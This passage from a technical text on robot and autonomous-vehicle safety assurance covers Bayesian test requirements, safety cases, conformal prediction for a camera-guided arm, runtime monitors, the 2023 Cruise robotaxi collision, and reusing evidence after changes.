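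A proof and a set of tests can also share a mistake in their requirements. If nobody has thought of parts falling from the gripper, for example, the testers count only blows from the arm, and neither the proof nor the tests reveal the hazard. Both can also miss a hazard if the engineers who assumed that nobody wears reflective gloves also choose the gloves for the camera test.

The sum for the bench arm needs another term for such omissions. If an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the team has overlooked a harm that occurs once in 10,000 hours, this adds one harm per million hours and almost doubles the total. Repeating the planned tests can't reduce that 1%. Having outsiders review the requirements, studying accidents at other workplaces, and asking observers to record anything that goes wrong all help more.

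### What earlier evidence is worth

The direct test of 3 million hours does not use what the engineers knew beforehand, including the proof. Bayesian methods can include this knowledge in a prior, which is the probability of each possible failure rate before the test, and then update it with the results.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, warn that a complete prior usually contains more detail than the assessor can justify. This matters most when a test produces few or no failures, because the conclusion then depends heavily on those details. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, needs only a partial judgement, such as a 90% probability that the system meets its design goal. Of the priors that fit this judgement, the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test.

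For a test without failures, the worst prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at the goal. The other 10% goes just above the limit that the assessor wants to rule out, where a system is unacceptable but as hard as possible to catch. If the goal is a system without faults, the confidence that the failure rate is below p after T failure-free hours is at least

q / (q + (1 − q) × e^(−pT))

Here q is the prior probability that the system is fault-free, and e^(−pT) is the chance that a system with a failure rate just above the limit survives the test. The table shows how many failure-free hours this formula requires for 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one per million hours.

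| Prior probability of a fault-free system | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.1 million |
| 0.5 | 2.9 million |
| 0.9 | 0.75 million |
| 0.95 | None |

A prior of 0.9 cuts the test from about 3 million hours to a quarter of that, while a sceptical prior makes it longer. Zhao and colleagues set the goal slightly short of perfection because hardware can always fail. With a goal of one failure per 100 million hours, a prior of 0.9 still requires only about 0.75 million hours of testing, so the change makes little difference here.

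One example is an automated car that should cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers in the United States. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is 90% sure before testing that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million, and one who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

The method is also much stricter after a failure. For a tighter limit of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, one death raises the requirement to 3.9 billion miles, even with a prior of 0.9. A uniform prior, which treats every failure probability as equally likely, would require about 1.2 billion. If the bench arm fails because of a design fault, it isn't fault-free, so the 0.75 million hours no longer apply.

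### Can anyone justify the prior?

The obvious objection is that the result depends too heavily on the prior. With a prior of 0.95, the arm would pass without any testing, so a supplier could meet the requirement just by choosing an optimistic prior. Zhao and colleagues call it "an unsolved problem" to support priors strong enough for the safety levels people want from automated vehicles.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest starting with the record of similar systems. An assessor would find out what share of systems verified in the same way showed no safety faults after long use, then lower this figure to allow for doubts about the data. Failure-free simulation could raise it again. But to show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of envelopes verified this way are fault-free, a robot supplier would need 29 earlier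 ones without a fault, all in use for long enough to reveal one. All three verified systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined had bugs, although not all the bugs were safety faults.

Even endless success in testing may not increase an assessor's confidence that a program is perfect, because a program with a tiny failure rate would also pass almost any test. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) therefore replaces perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure probability so low that nobody expects a failure during the system's life.

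In one example, a program counts as quasi-perfect if it fails at most once per million demands. Before testing, the upper limit on the probability that the program is not quasi-perfect is 78%, a value loosely inspired by an experiment in which six of 27 versions of the same program never failed in testing. The limit is still 74% after 100,000 tests without a failure, but falls to 0.014% after 10 million. Testing therefore makes little difference until the number of tests is several times the number of demands per tolerated failure. A computer can run a short program that many times, but testing a physical arm that often is not feasible.

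Defenders of the method can reply that engineers who refuse to state a prior may be using an implausible one without noticing. For a test without failures, the classical result is almost the same as the Bayesian result with a uniform prior, which treats a car that causes a death in nine miles out of ten as being as likely as a safe one. An assessor who rejects a prior of 0.9 can also look up the result for 0.5, which is easier than arguing about the shape of a distribution.

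The reply is fair, but it doesn't make 0.9 a good estimate for a new robot. Skipping more than 2 million hours of testing because of one opinion with so little evidence is hard to defend. The method is safer for less demanding requirements, where the team can check the prior by running the full test. For example, to show at most one failure per 1,000 miles, a team with a strong prior needs less than 1,000 miles of testing, and the classical method needs only two to three times as many.

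With the other illustrative values unchanged, the total at the bench stays below ten breaches per million hours as long as the probability of a defective envelope is below about 9%, so the safety claim doesn't need a strong prior. Littlewood and Rushby regard values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 as credible for a thoroughly verified channel. Even at one in 100, the total is 2.1 breaches per million hours.

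An assessor also has to consider how high the risk could be if a limit is wrong. In another example in the 2017 paper, the assessor is 95% confident that one channel fails in fewer than one demand in 100,000, and 95% confident that the chance of the other channel not being quasi-perfect is below one in 100. Multiplying the limits and adding the doubts gives 90% confidence that the system fails in fewer than about two demands per 10 million. But the average failure probability could still be as high as 5%, because both values could be as high as 1 if the assessor is wrong. If the assessor is certain that they can't exceed one in 1,000 and one in ten, respectively, the average is at most about five in a million. The bench team should therefore state a worst credible value for each factor as well as a 95% limit.

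### Setting out the argument

Reviewers can't judge a figure such as 1.2 harms per million hours without the reasoning behind it. A safety case sets out this reasoning in writing. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for the British defence laboratory Dstl, offer safety case templates for autonomous systems that use machine learning. Each case has claims about the system, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims.

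The developers divide the main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support or refute each one. They also state side claims that justify each division. For example, dividing the bench arm's risk into three products is valid only if the products cover every way harm can occur.

Bloomfield and colleagues also ask reviewers to look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might fail. Some are evidence that the claim is false, such as a log showing that the scanner missed a visitor. Others only weaken the support for it, for instance if the testers used new gloves but the assembler's gloves are covered in oil. Reviewers can find more defeaters by writing a counter-case, which argues that the robot is dangerous.

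| Part of the safety case | Content for the bench arm |
|---|---|
| Main claim | At most one breach per 100,000 hours under the listed conditions, with 95% confidence |
| Argument | The proof rules out harm inside Ω; the sum limits it elsewhere |
| Side claims | The sum leaves out no way for harm to occur; the staged trials resemble real use |
| Smaller claims | One upper limit for each factor |
| Evidence | Proof, list of assumptions, site films, dummy trials, stop tests |
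| Defeaters | Oily gloves; a sensor shared by the envelope and task controller; a harm missing from the specification |

The developers answer a defeater with new evidence or a change to the system, and record the answer in the case. Bloomfield and colleagues say that calculating how much confidence remains after all the doubts is still a research topic, and that people often have to judge it without numbers. The doubt about the gloves is easier to settle, because the team can repeat the camera trials with oily gloves, or the employer can require clean gloves and check them at the start of each shift.

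## A worked case: a camera-guided arm beside a worker

Thumm, Frei and colleagues built a camera system that combines a learned component, a statistical test and a formally verified envelope, and published its PFH_D calculation. A neural network predicts where a person's joints will be over the next 0.4 seconds, and a statistical method puts a sphere of possible positions around each prediction. Before the arm makes each short movement, SARA shield uses these spheres to check whether the arm could touch the person before stopping.

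Their upper limit of 9.5 dangerous failures in ten million hours holds with 99.999% confidence, but they call it "necessary but not sufficient" for performance level d. An assessor can see how much is missing by following the calculation from the cameras to the final figure.

### From images to a prediction

Two cameras take 25 images a second. One network finds 13 joints in each image and estimates how uncertain each position is. The software combines the two views into three-dimensional positions. A second network takes the last 50 poses, which cover two seconds, and predicts the next ten.

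The researchers trained and tested the system on Human3.6M, a public dataset of recorded human movements. When they gave the second network exact past positions, its predictions were off by an average of 22 millimetres after 0.08 seconds and 69 millimetres after 0.4 seconds. The 0.4-second result is only modestly better than assuming that the person stays still, which gave an average error of 88 millimetres in earlier work with more joints. Rare large errors matter more for safety than the average, and the spheres have to be big enough to cover nearly all of them.

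### Setting the size of the spheres

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a margin for new predictions. Suppose the bench team records 99 reaches that were not in the network's training data, runs the network on them and sorts the 99 errors by size. If the 90th smallest error is 6 centimetres, a sphere with that radius around the next prediction will contain the hand with at least 90% probability. This is because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and in 90 of them it is no larger than 6 centimetres.

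For N held-out errors and a permitted miss rate ε, the radius is the k-th smallest error, where

k = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

Thumm, Frei and colleagues permitted one miss in 10,000 for each joint at each predicted moment. This rate requires at least 9,999 held-out cases. With fewer, k would be larger than N, so no error in the list would be large enough.

They also let the size of each sphere vary with the network's uncertainty. Before ranking the errors, they divide each one by the uncertainty the network predicted for it, so the result is a factor instead of a distance. If the factor is 5, a clearly visible wrist with an uncertainty of 2 centimetres gets a radius of 10 centimetres, and a half-hidden wrist with an uncertainty of 4 centimetres gets a radius of 20.

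The method works with any predictor, because a poor one gets larger spheres. But it requires the new cases to be exchangeable with the old ones, and successive moments of one movement are too alike to count as separate cases. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which uses conformal prediction to detect failures of two-armed robots, reduces this problem by computing one score per complete run. Thumm, Frei and colleagues calibrated their spheres on half of one person's recordings, which probably contain far fewer than 9,999 independent cases. On a different person, the joints left their spheres 1.6 times in 10,000 instead of once.

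This version of SARA shield draws each capsule around the spheres of two neighbouring joints and adds the thickness of the limb, rather than letting the capsule grow at top speed from the start. Between predicted moments, the radius still grows at 2.0 metres per second, the hand speed in ISO 13855, but by at most 8 centimetres before the next prediction applies.

The median sphere had a volume of 0.090 cubic metres. For spheres that grow at 2.0 metres per second from the last measured position, the median was 0.686 cubic metres, or 7.6 times as much. This smaller volume only halves the radius, from about 55 to 28 centimetres, but a 27-centimetre reduction would still be very useful at a shared bench.

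### Rebuilding the PFH_D

A prediction fails if any of the 13 joints leaves its sphere at any of the ten predicted moments. Most such failures are harmless, because the arm is somewhere else. A failure is dangerous only if the arm touches the person after the shield has approved the movement, so the researchers multiply three factors:

PFH_D ≤ checks per hour × P(prediction fails) × P(undetected contact, if it fails)

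| Factor | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Safety checks per hour | 900,000 | One every 4 milliseconds |
| Probability that a prediction fails | At most 0.013 | Recordings of one test person |
| Probability that a failed prediction leads to undetected contact | At most 81 in a trillion | 4 cases in 265 billion simulated placements |
| Product | At most 9.5 in ten million | |

For the second factor, the researchers had to allow for overlap between predictions. Each prediction uses 50 past poses and shares 49 of them with the next, so failures come in clusters. They therefore divided the number of predictions by 2L, where L measures how long failures tend to persist and the 2 corrects for near-duplicate recordings in the dataset. If L were 25, 10,000 predictions would count as 200.

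For the third factor, the researchers replayed the 436 failed predictions at random positions within 10 metres of a simulated arm, at random moments of a pick-and-place movement. Four of the 265 billion placements led to undetected contact, a rate of about 15 in a trillion. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound on this rate is 81 in a trillion. At that rate, the expected number of undetected contacts would be 21.5, and the chance of seeing four or fewer would be 0.0005%. The bound on the second factor has the same chance of being wrong, which gives 99.999% confidence in both together.

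The first factor is conservative because it can count one mistake many times. The cameras deliver only 90,000 pairs of images an hour, so the shield checks each prediction about ten times. A dangerous mistake that lasted half a second would count 125 times, although it could injure the person only once.

The correction for overlap is a strength of this calculation. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues make no such correction in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*. Their network missed 1,897 of 7,532 people, or about 25%, in a deliberately difficult set of images. They calculate the probability of missing someone in nine images in a row as 0.25⁹, or about four in a million, which is below the limit of one in 100,000 per hour for level b.

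They state that this calculation requires independent errors, but their own examples suggest that the errors are not independent. Someone who bends down to tie a shoe stays bent for far more than nine images, and the network may miss the person in all of them for the same reason. The calculation also compares a probability per group of nine images with a rate per hour. At 25 images a second, there are 10,000 such groups in an hour, so even with independent errors the system would miss a person who was always present about once every 25 hours.

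### Larger spheres, fewer failures

Thumm, Frei and colleagues repeated the test with other ways of setting the spheres:

| Method | Median volume | Volume exceeded by the largest 5% | Joint positions missed | Dangerous cases | PFH_D limit, per ten million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth at 2.0 m/s, as in ISO 13855 | 0.686 m³ | 3.2 m³ | 5 per million | 0 | 1.6 |
| One factor for the whole prediction | 0.413 m³ | 6.4 m³ | 1 per million | 0 | 0.19 |
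| A separate factor for each joint and moment | 0.090 m³ | 0.65 m³ | 160 per million | 4 | 9.5 |
| The network's own uncertainty, without calibration | 0.011 m³ | 0.17 m³ | 6,800 per million | 24,722 | 161,000 |

The last row gives the strongest reason to calibrate. If the engineers had used the network's own estimate of its uncertainty, the limit would have been one dangerous failure in about 62 hours.

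The second row shows the stricter version of the method, which uses the largest error anywhere in a prediction so that all 130 spheres (13 joints at ten moments) are valid at the same time with the chosen probability. This lowers the PFH_D limit by a factor of 50. The median sphere is still 40% smaller than with the ISO speed, but the largest are about twice as big, so the arm would stop more often when the network's predictions are uncertain.

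The limits in the first two rows depend on how long the simulation ran, since neither method produced a dangerous case. For the first row, the published formula gives 1.2 instead of 1.6. The discrepancy doesn't change the ranking, but the developers should explain it in a safety case.

### What an assessor would question

The test data come from one person. If the bench team treats people the way it treated glove types, a clean result with one person doesn't rule out that the system does worse with up to 95% of others. Body size, clothing and style of movement could all matter. The researchers plan to repeat the calculation with a larger and more varied set of movements.

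The 265 billion placements don't solve this problem, because they reuse the same 436 failures about 600 million times each. The simulation measures very precisely how dangerous these failures are, but it can't include any other kind, and the 99.999% doesn't account for kinds that are missing. A kind that made up one in 200 of all failures would be absent from a sample of 436 independent failures 11% of the time. If failures of that kind led to undetected contact in one placement in a million, the true probability of contact would be about 60 times the published limit.

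The researchers also removed every movement faster than 2.0 metres per second from the test. This makes the comparison with ISO 13855 fair, since that method assumes nobody moves faster, but it also means the PFH_D excludes some of the movements that are hardest to predict. At the bench, the separate term for assumption violations would still have to cover these faster movements.

Another gap is that the calibration doesn't cover reused predictions. When a monitor rejects the current image or movement as unfamiliar, the system continues with its previous prediction. In the test of the full system, only about 75% of moments had a valid new prediction. Reusing old predictions avoids needless stops, and the researchers argue that an old prediction is more trustworthy than one based on an unfamiliar image. That's plausible, but the PFH_D calculation should then include reused predictions at the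 rate they occur.

The monitor needs a harder test too. It distinguished the training images from pictures of tigers almost perfectly, but a bench team would want to know how it handles oily gloves and half-hidden hands. In the PFH_D test it removed only two of the 436 failures, and the limit rose slightly, from 9.48 to 9.50 in ten million, apparently because the monitor discarded good predictions at a higher rate than bad ones.

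The restriction to one person in view also means that the bench arm would need a separate procedure for the assembler's arrival and departure.

Prediction speed is another problem. On a powerful desktop computer, the median time from image to prediction was 66 milliseconds, long enough for a hand to move 13 centimetres. The researchers leave guaranteed response times to future work.

Even if all these tests turned out well, the system would not reach level d in its present form. It has a single channel, so one broken part can disable the protection. The PFH_D limit covers wrong predictions but not hardware faults, and the two failure rates must be added together. Wrong predictions already account for 9.5 of the permitted ten failures per ten million hours, which would leave only 0.5 for the cameras, the computer and the brakes.

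Kurzidem and colleagues supplement their network with a conventional motion detector, which can detect someone in an unusual pose or a fire-protection suit. A similar detector could help at the bench, but it would miss a person who stands still, and it wouldn't be an independent channel if it used the same cameras.

The trial on a real robot doesn't fill these gaps. The researchers report that the arm always stopped before the person could reach it, but they don't say how many times they tested this. The arm also used a single camera with a depth sensor, while the PFH_D applies to two ordinary cameras.

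### More time beside the arm

If a person were in the arm's path for 23 minutes per hour instead of the simulated 2.3, the limit would rise tenfold, to 9.5 dangerous failures per million hours. That is in the range for level b, and it would use up almost all of the ten breaches per million hours that the bench claim allows. This calculation assumes that predictions fail as often near the arm as elsewhere, and that dangerous failures increase in proportion to the time a person spends in the arm's path.

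Multiplying the limit by ten is a little pessimistic. If the researchers repeated the simulation with the worker present ten times as much and found 40 dangerous cases, the larger count would reduce the relative uncertainty, and the limit would be about 3.3 per million hours. That is still more than three times the maximum for level d.

The assembler is present for 6.5 hours of an eight-hour shift, or 49 minutes per hour. If all of this time counted as time in the arm's path, the simple calculation would give 20 failures per million hours, twice what the claim allows. The stricter version with one factor for the whole prediction would stay at about 0.4, which is within level d. The stricter version is therefore the better choice for a bench where somebody works all day, even though the arm would stop more often.

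The assumption of proportionality may be too optimistic, because the arm can hide a nearby hand from the cameras, and people who handle parts move their hands more than people who walk past. The team can check the assumption by recording the assembler at the bench and replaying those movements in the positions where they occurred.

### People who react to the robot

The people in the dataset weren't working beside this arm, and in the simulation they can't adapt to it as a real assembler would.

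Such adaptation creates a circular problem. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a car and a pedestrian. Recordings of people crossing in front of a slow car are not exchangeable with their behaviour when the car accelerates. Likewise, if the bench team uses smaller spheres, the arm moves faster and closer to the assembler, the assembler's behaviour changes, and the recordings that justified the smaller spheres no longer apply.

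They propose starting with spheres large enough to be safe whatever the robot does. After the robot has run for a while, the team recalibrates on the new recordings. Before changing the robot's behaviour, the team adds a margin for how far people's movements could shift in response. If the assembler's hand shifted by at most 2 centimetres for every 0.1 metres per second of extra arm speed, raising the speed by 0.3 metres per second would add 6 centimetres to each sphere's radius. The team then repeats the process. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, also recalibrate repeatedly and give conditions under which the process stabilises.

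The order of the steps is sensible, and the bench team could start with the ISO speed limit. But the guarantee depends on a limit on how strongly people react, and the 2-centimetre figure in this example is invented. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume that a small change in the robot's motion can cause only a proportionally small change in the person's, which may not hold for someone who is startled.

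### Slowing the arm in a factory

If an arm would not injure anyone it hit, its safety depends less on predictions. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, describe a deployment that relied partly on contact being harmless. They all work for Neuromeka, the South Korean robot maker whose factory hosted the trial.

Two arms inserted and soldered the cables of electric motors, using learned controllers for the variable parts of the job and fixed movements for the rest. They ran for 5 hours and 10 minutes without a fence and finished 108 motors. Two of the 324 cable connections failed. Workers came to the station every 12 to 15 minutes to load parts and collect motors.

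A laser sensor and another neural network monitored the surroundings. The arms stopped if the network detected something in their workspace, and slowed to 70% of normal speed if it detected something in a zone extending 0.3 to 0.6 metres beyond the table. Kim and colleagues reported that the arms' kinetic energy in this slower mode peaked at 0.295 joules, below the 0.49 joules that SARA shield allows for a blunt blow to the hand.

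It was also 2.7 times the limit of 0.11 joules for the face. Kim and colleagues left out head contact because the grippers work at heights of 0.9 to 1.2 metres, below the heads of most standing adults. This exclusion restricts the operating conditions instead of the robot, and it fails when somebody bends down to pick up a dropped cable. They note that slowing to about 43% of normal speed would satisfy the face limit as well. Since energy grows with the square of speed, 43% gives 0.111 joules, just over the limit, so 42% would be safer.

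The comparison covers only blunt contact, but one of the arms carries a soldering iron. Even the lower of the two arms' peak energies, 0.167 joules, exceeds every limit that Thumm and colleagues use for a hand clamped by a sharp shape. An energy limit also can't prevent burns, because a hot tip can burn someone at any speed.

At full speed, the peak energy would be about 0.6 joules, above the limit for the hand. The arms therefore stay within that limit only if the network detects people in time. The network updates ten times a second, while a hand moving at 2.0 metres per second crosses the narrowest part of the slow zone in 0.15 seconds. Kim and colleagues describe the network as a research prototype without safety certification.

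The threshold for stopping is also a concern. The network divides the workspace into cubes with 5-centimetre sides and stops the arms when more than 0.1% of them appear occupied. With the published dimensions, that is at least nine cubes, or about 1.1 litres. A forearm would probably fill that many, but a flat hand might not.

The trial is good evidence that learned controllers can do useful work on a production line for several hours, but it provides very little evidence about rare injuries. Even if the arms never touched anyone, a trial of 5 hours and 10 minutes would show with 95% confidence only that contact happens less often than about once every 1.7 hours. The energy calculation supports a much stronger claim about a blunt blow to the hand in the slow zone, because it doesn't depend on how long the trial lasted.

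## Keeping the claim valid after deployment

The bench arm's figure of 1.2 harms per million hours applies only to one version of the arm at one bench, with the people and parts that the team observed. Six months later, the camera lens may be greasy, a new colleague may have started, and somebody may have installed an update. The employer has to notice such changes, keep people safe while they last, and decide which of the old evidence is still valid.

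### Three monitors

One monitor checks the attributes of the operational design domain (ODD), such as light and the number of people. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes such a monitor for a car that parks itself. The analysis starts from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and traces its causes back to conditions that a sensor can measure, such as fog or rain. During operation, a probability model combines the current measurements into a confidence that the car's object detector is working correctly. A robot could slow down when this confidence drops, before it reaches a hard limit.

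They also use simulated runs to adjust the limits automatically. People need to review the resulting rules, because the published ones contradict each other. In otherwise identical conditions, one rule excludes all speeds above 44 kilometres per hour, while the next allows speeds above 57 unless the rain is very heavy.

An ODD monitor misses anything that its attributes don't describe, such as grease on the camera lens. A second monitor therefore checks for inputs unlike the training data. Dario and colleagues built a simple one for their runway-detection network. It measures four properties of each image, including brightness and the amount of edges, and rejects the image if any is extreme compared with the training images. They combined it with an ODD monitor and a monitor of the network's internal signals, which can reveal errors on images that look ordinary.

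| Monitor | Images with an error that got through | Images rejected although the network was right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% |
| ODD attributes | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Unfamiliar images | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Internal signals | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the monitors caught only about half of the errors, and Dario and colleagues consider the loss of usable images too high for safety-critical systems. The monitor for unfamiliar images was also erratic. With light noise added, it rejected nearly all images, including the many that the network still handled correctly. With a medium "frosted" blur, it let through about 85% of the errors.

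The bench arm also needs a third monitor to measure how close the robot is to hurting someone, which the other monitors don't do. It tracks the safety margin by subtracting the protective separation distance from the gap between hand and arm, and by comparing the arm's actual stopping distance with the model's limit. It can detect the effect of a worn brake or a fast hand even if nobody knows the cause. It misses a hand that the camera doesn't detect, because the calculated gap then looks large. It can also warn too late, so watching whether the margin shrinks from week to week is often more useful than relying on a single alarm.

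Missed alarms affect different parts of the risk calculation. The ODD monitor's misses determine the rate of undetected exits. Based on bench tests, the calculation allows for one miss in 20,000 exits. If dirt on the scanner raises that rate to one in 5,000, the total risk rises from 1.2 to 4.2 harms per million hours.

Unfamiliar inputs that the second monitor misses count as assumption violations. If an unfamiliar input arrives every ten hours and the monitor misses one in 100, the violation rate doubles from 0.001 to 0.002 per hour. The third monitor lowers the share of violations that end in harm, but each time it fails to raise an alarm, that reduction gets smaller.

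Multiplying the miss rates of several monitors can underestimate how often they all miss the same exit. If two monitors each miss one exit in 100, multiplying predicts that both will miss one in 10,000. But if one exit in 1,000 blinds the camera they share, both will miss at least one in 1,000. Multiplying would have worked fairly well in the runway experiment, where it predicts an undetected error in 10.0% of images and the real figure was 10.5%. However, the miss rates there were about 80%, so the result is little evidence about rare shared failures.

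### Leaving the operating conditions

The time the arm has to respond depends on the condition. A visitor's hand that crosses the boundary two metres from the arm at 2.0 metres per second reaches the protective separation distance of 1.25 metres after 0.38 seconds, so the scanner has to trigger the stop within that time. Daylight fades over minutes. A trolley parked beside the bench may go unnoticed until the inspection before the next shift, in which case the arm runs with a wrong map for half a shift on average.

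Engineers also have to choose which state the robot goes to. In automated driving, a "minimal risk condition" is a stable, stopped condition meant to reduce the risk of a crash. Brettin and colleagues distinguish it from a safe state, in which the system poses no unreasonable risk, because a stopped vehicle can still be in a dangerous place.

They also describe an exit in which the fallback fails. An automated car reaches roadworks outside its ODD, and a remote operator guides it through. If the connection drops halfway, the operator can't steer the car, and its own software wasn't designed for those conditions. The bench arm would have the same problem if it responded to a camera fault by switching to a slow mode that relies on the camera.

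| Exit at the bench | Time available | Response | Who may restart the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visitor enters the area | 0.38 seconds | Stop | The assembler, once the area is clear |
| The light drops below 500 lux | Usually minutes | Slow down, then stop | The assembler, once the light is back |
| The camera loses a hand near the arm | None to spare | Stop and treat the hand as still there | The assembler, once the camera sees both hands |
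| The arm touches someone unexpectedly | None | Stay still, but let the person push the arm away | A supervisor who has looked at the person and the arm |
| A stop takes longer than the model allows | Until the next stop | Lock the arm | A technician, after a repair and a brake test |

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi stopped and then moved again, worsening a woman's injuries. Cruise (2024), the General Motors subsidiary that operated the car, filed the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation report with the California Public Utilities Commission. The filing includes a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

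A human driver in the next lane hit the woman and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked a quarter of a second before it struck her at 30 kilometres per hour, and its left front wheel ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres per hour.

Exponent found that the car made this second movement because its software had wrongly classified the event as a side collision. The software responded to side collisions by stopping in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but an error in its map made the software reject the position. The woman's legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them.

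*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the report's separate timelines. The car waited only about a twentieth of a second before moving again. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the car should at least have needed their approval to move again, because it had recently tracked a pedestrian who was probably hit and then lost track of her.

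The car finally stopped because of a monitor unrelated to recognising people. The woman's body resisted the car's movement and one wheel spun, which put the car into a degraded mode. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 30 metres. The car still took five seconds to stop after the wheel began to slip, partly because the degraded mode slowed it gradually.

Pulling over is a reasonable response to many collisions, since a car that stays in a traffic lane can cause another. It was the wrong response here because the software had too little information about what had happened. A bench arm doesn't block traffic, so after contact it can nearly always stay still until a person has checked what happened. Retracting automatically might free a hand, but it might also pull on a caught sleeve.

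Exponent found no hardware or software failure, according to Koopman, so a PFH_D based on component faults wouldn't have covered this event. Driving experience wouldn't have helped much either. Cruise said this was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, so those miles included no test of how the car behaves with an injured person underneath it. Exit behaviour needs its own staged tests, including some in which the robot's assessment of the situation is wrong.

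### What a change invalidates

A new part or a new colleague rarely invalidates all the evidence. The table applies to the bench arm, provided the arm's supervisor runs on a separate computer.

| Change | Proof | Test evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody finds an error in the specification or the proof checker | Void until corrected | Still valid for what the team measured |
| New gloves, or an update to the camera's network | Valid if the camera still meets its error limit | Camera tests void |
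| New assembler | Valid if body size is within the assumed range | Hand-speed and hard-contact counts void |
| New task controller | Valid | Task controller's harm rate void; people may also move differently |
| New gripper or heavier parts | Void until engineers update the model | Contact, stopping and camera tests void |
| New supervisor software | Void | Stopping and exit tests void; films of people still valid |
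| New site | Void until engineers check the map and assumptions | Exposure, exit and hand-speed data void; camera tests void if the light or background differs |

In the second row, the theorem remains valid after the update, but nobody knows whether its assumption about the camera still holds. The arm shouldn't run beside people until the team has repeated the camera tests.

### Carrying old evidence into new conditions

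Declaring old tests void is safe but wasteful if the new conditions are easier than the old ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, a paper from August 2026, propose a way to keep part of their value. They consider an automated car that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer with the same software. Before looking at the driving record, the assessor states three beliefs:

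- With probability θ, the car fails in at most a fraction ε of winter scenarios.
- The same holds for summer.
- With probability φ, summer is no worse than winter.

Conservative Bayesian inference then gives the lowest confidence these beliefs allow in the summer claim. A good winter record raises this confidence because the third belief links the two failure rates.

In the numerical example, ε is one in 10,000, θ is 80% and φ is 90%. The claim is that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter evidence, the published confidence in this claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off, so a million winter scenarios would replace fewer than 120,000 summer ones.

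The published confidence seems too high for the beliefs the paper states. With no winter evidence, a prior could put 80% of the probability on a failure rate of one in 10,000 and 20% on a rate just above one in 1,000. That prior fits all three beliefs and gives a confidence of 82.7%. With the 1,000 winter scenarios, another prior that fits the beliefs gives about 84.7%. The paper omits the proof, which may rely on a further assumption, so an assessor should recalculate the example before using the method.

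The belief that summer is no worse also needs better support. The example bases the 90% on a drop in difficult scenarios from 14% to 9%, without a formula connecting the two. Similarly, a quieter bench may have fewer visitors but more shiny parts that confuse the camera. The method is still reasonable for a new site once the team has compared such conditions. It doesn't cover new software, which the researchers leave to future work.

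### When the records leave something out

The quality of evidence from daily use is limited by the quality of the log. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (August 2026) study a monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Their illustrative log contains 50,000 decisions under one set of conditions, with two failures of each kind. A less detailed log might record only that there were four failures, without separating the two kinds.

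The missing detail makes no difference as long as nothing fails. In the first scenario, where the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the monitor fails at most about once in nine billion decisions, the number of failure-free decisions needed for 95% confidence in a chosen limit is the same with either log.

After a single failure, the time needed to restore confidence depends heavily on which log the assessor has. Suppose the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. With the crude log, which shows only that the monitor failed, about ten billion further correct decisions restore the 95% confidence. With the detailed log, which shows the kind of failure, the cautious calculation requires about ten trillion. If 1,000 cameras each check 30 images a second, the correct decisions before the mistake take about a year, and the recovery takes four days with the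 crude log or more than ten years with the detailed one.

Under a weaker prior, confidence never recovers after a missed danger. If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor has no chance of missing a danger, a single miss proves that this monitor isn't of that kind, however many successes follow. Confidence can recover only if the assessor has grounds to believe that even good monitors occasionally fail in both ways.

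A worst-case prior doesn't make up for a poor log, because it is the worst one only for the data that the assessor enters. For old logs, Salako and Muhammad suggest repeating the calculation for every possible division of the failures into kinds and using the lowest resulting confidence.

Their results assume that each decision is independent of the one before. When they allowed for doubt about this assumption, more failure-free operation at first raised confidence but eventually lowered it, because a long run without failures may simply mean that conditions haven't changed. For example, a bench camera might see the same gloves every day for a year. The results also assume that every label in the log is correct and that neither the software nor the environment has changed significantly.

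### What to record, and when to withdraw the claim

The employer should log the hours of shared operation and every intervention, near miss and exit. Each entry should include the software version, the ODD conditions, the sensor data and the type of failure, if any. Near misses need a fixed definition, such as a gap below 5 centimetres while the arm is moving faster than 0.5 metres per second.

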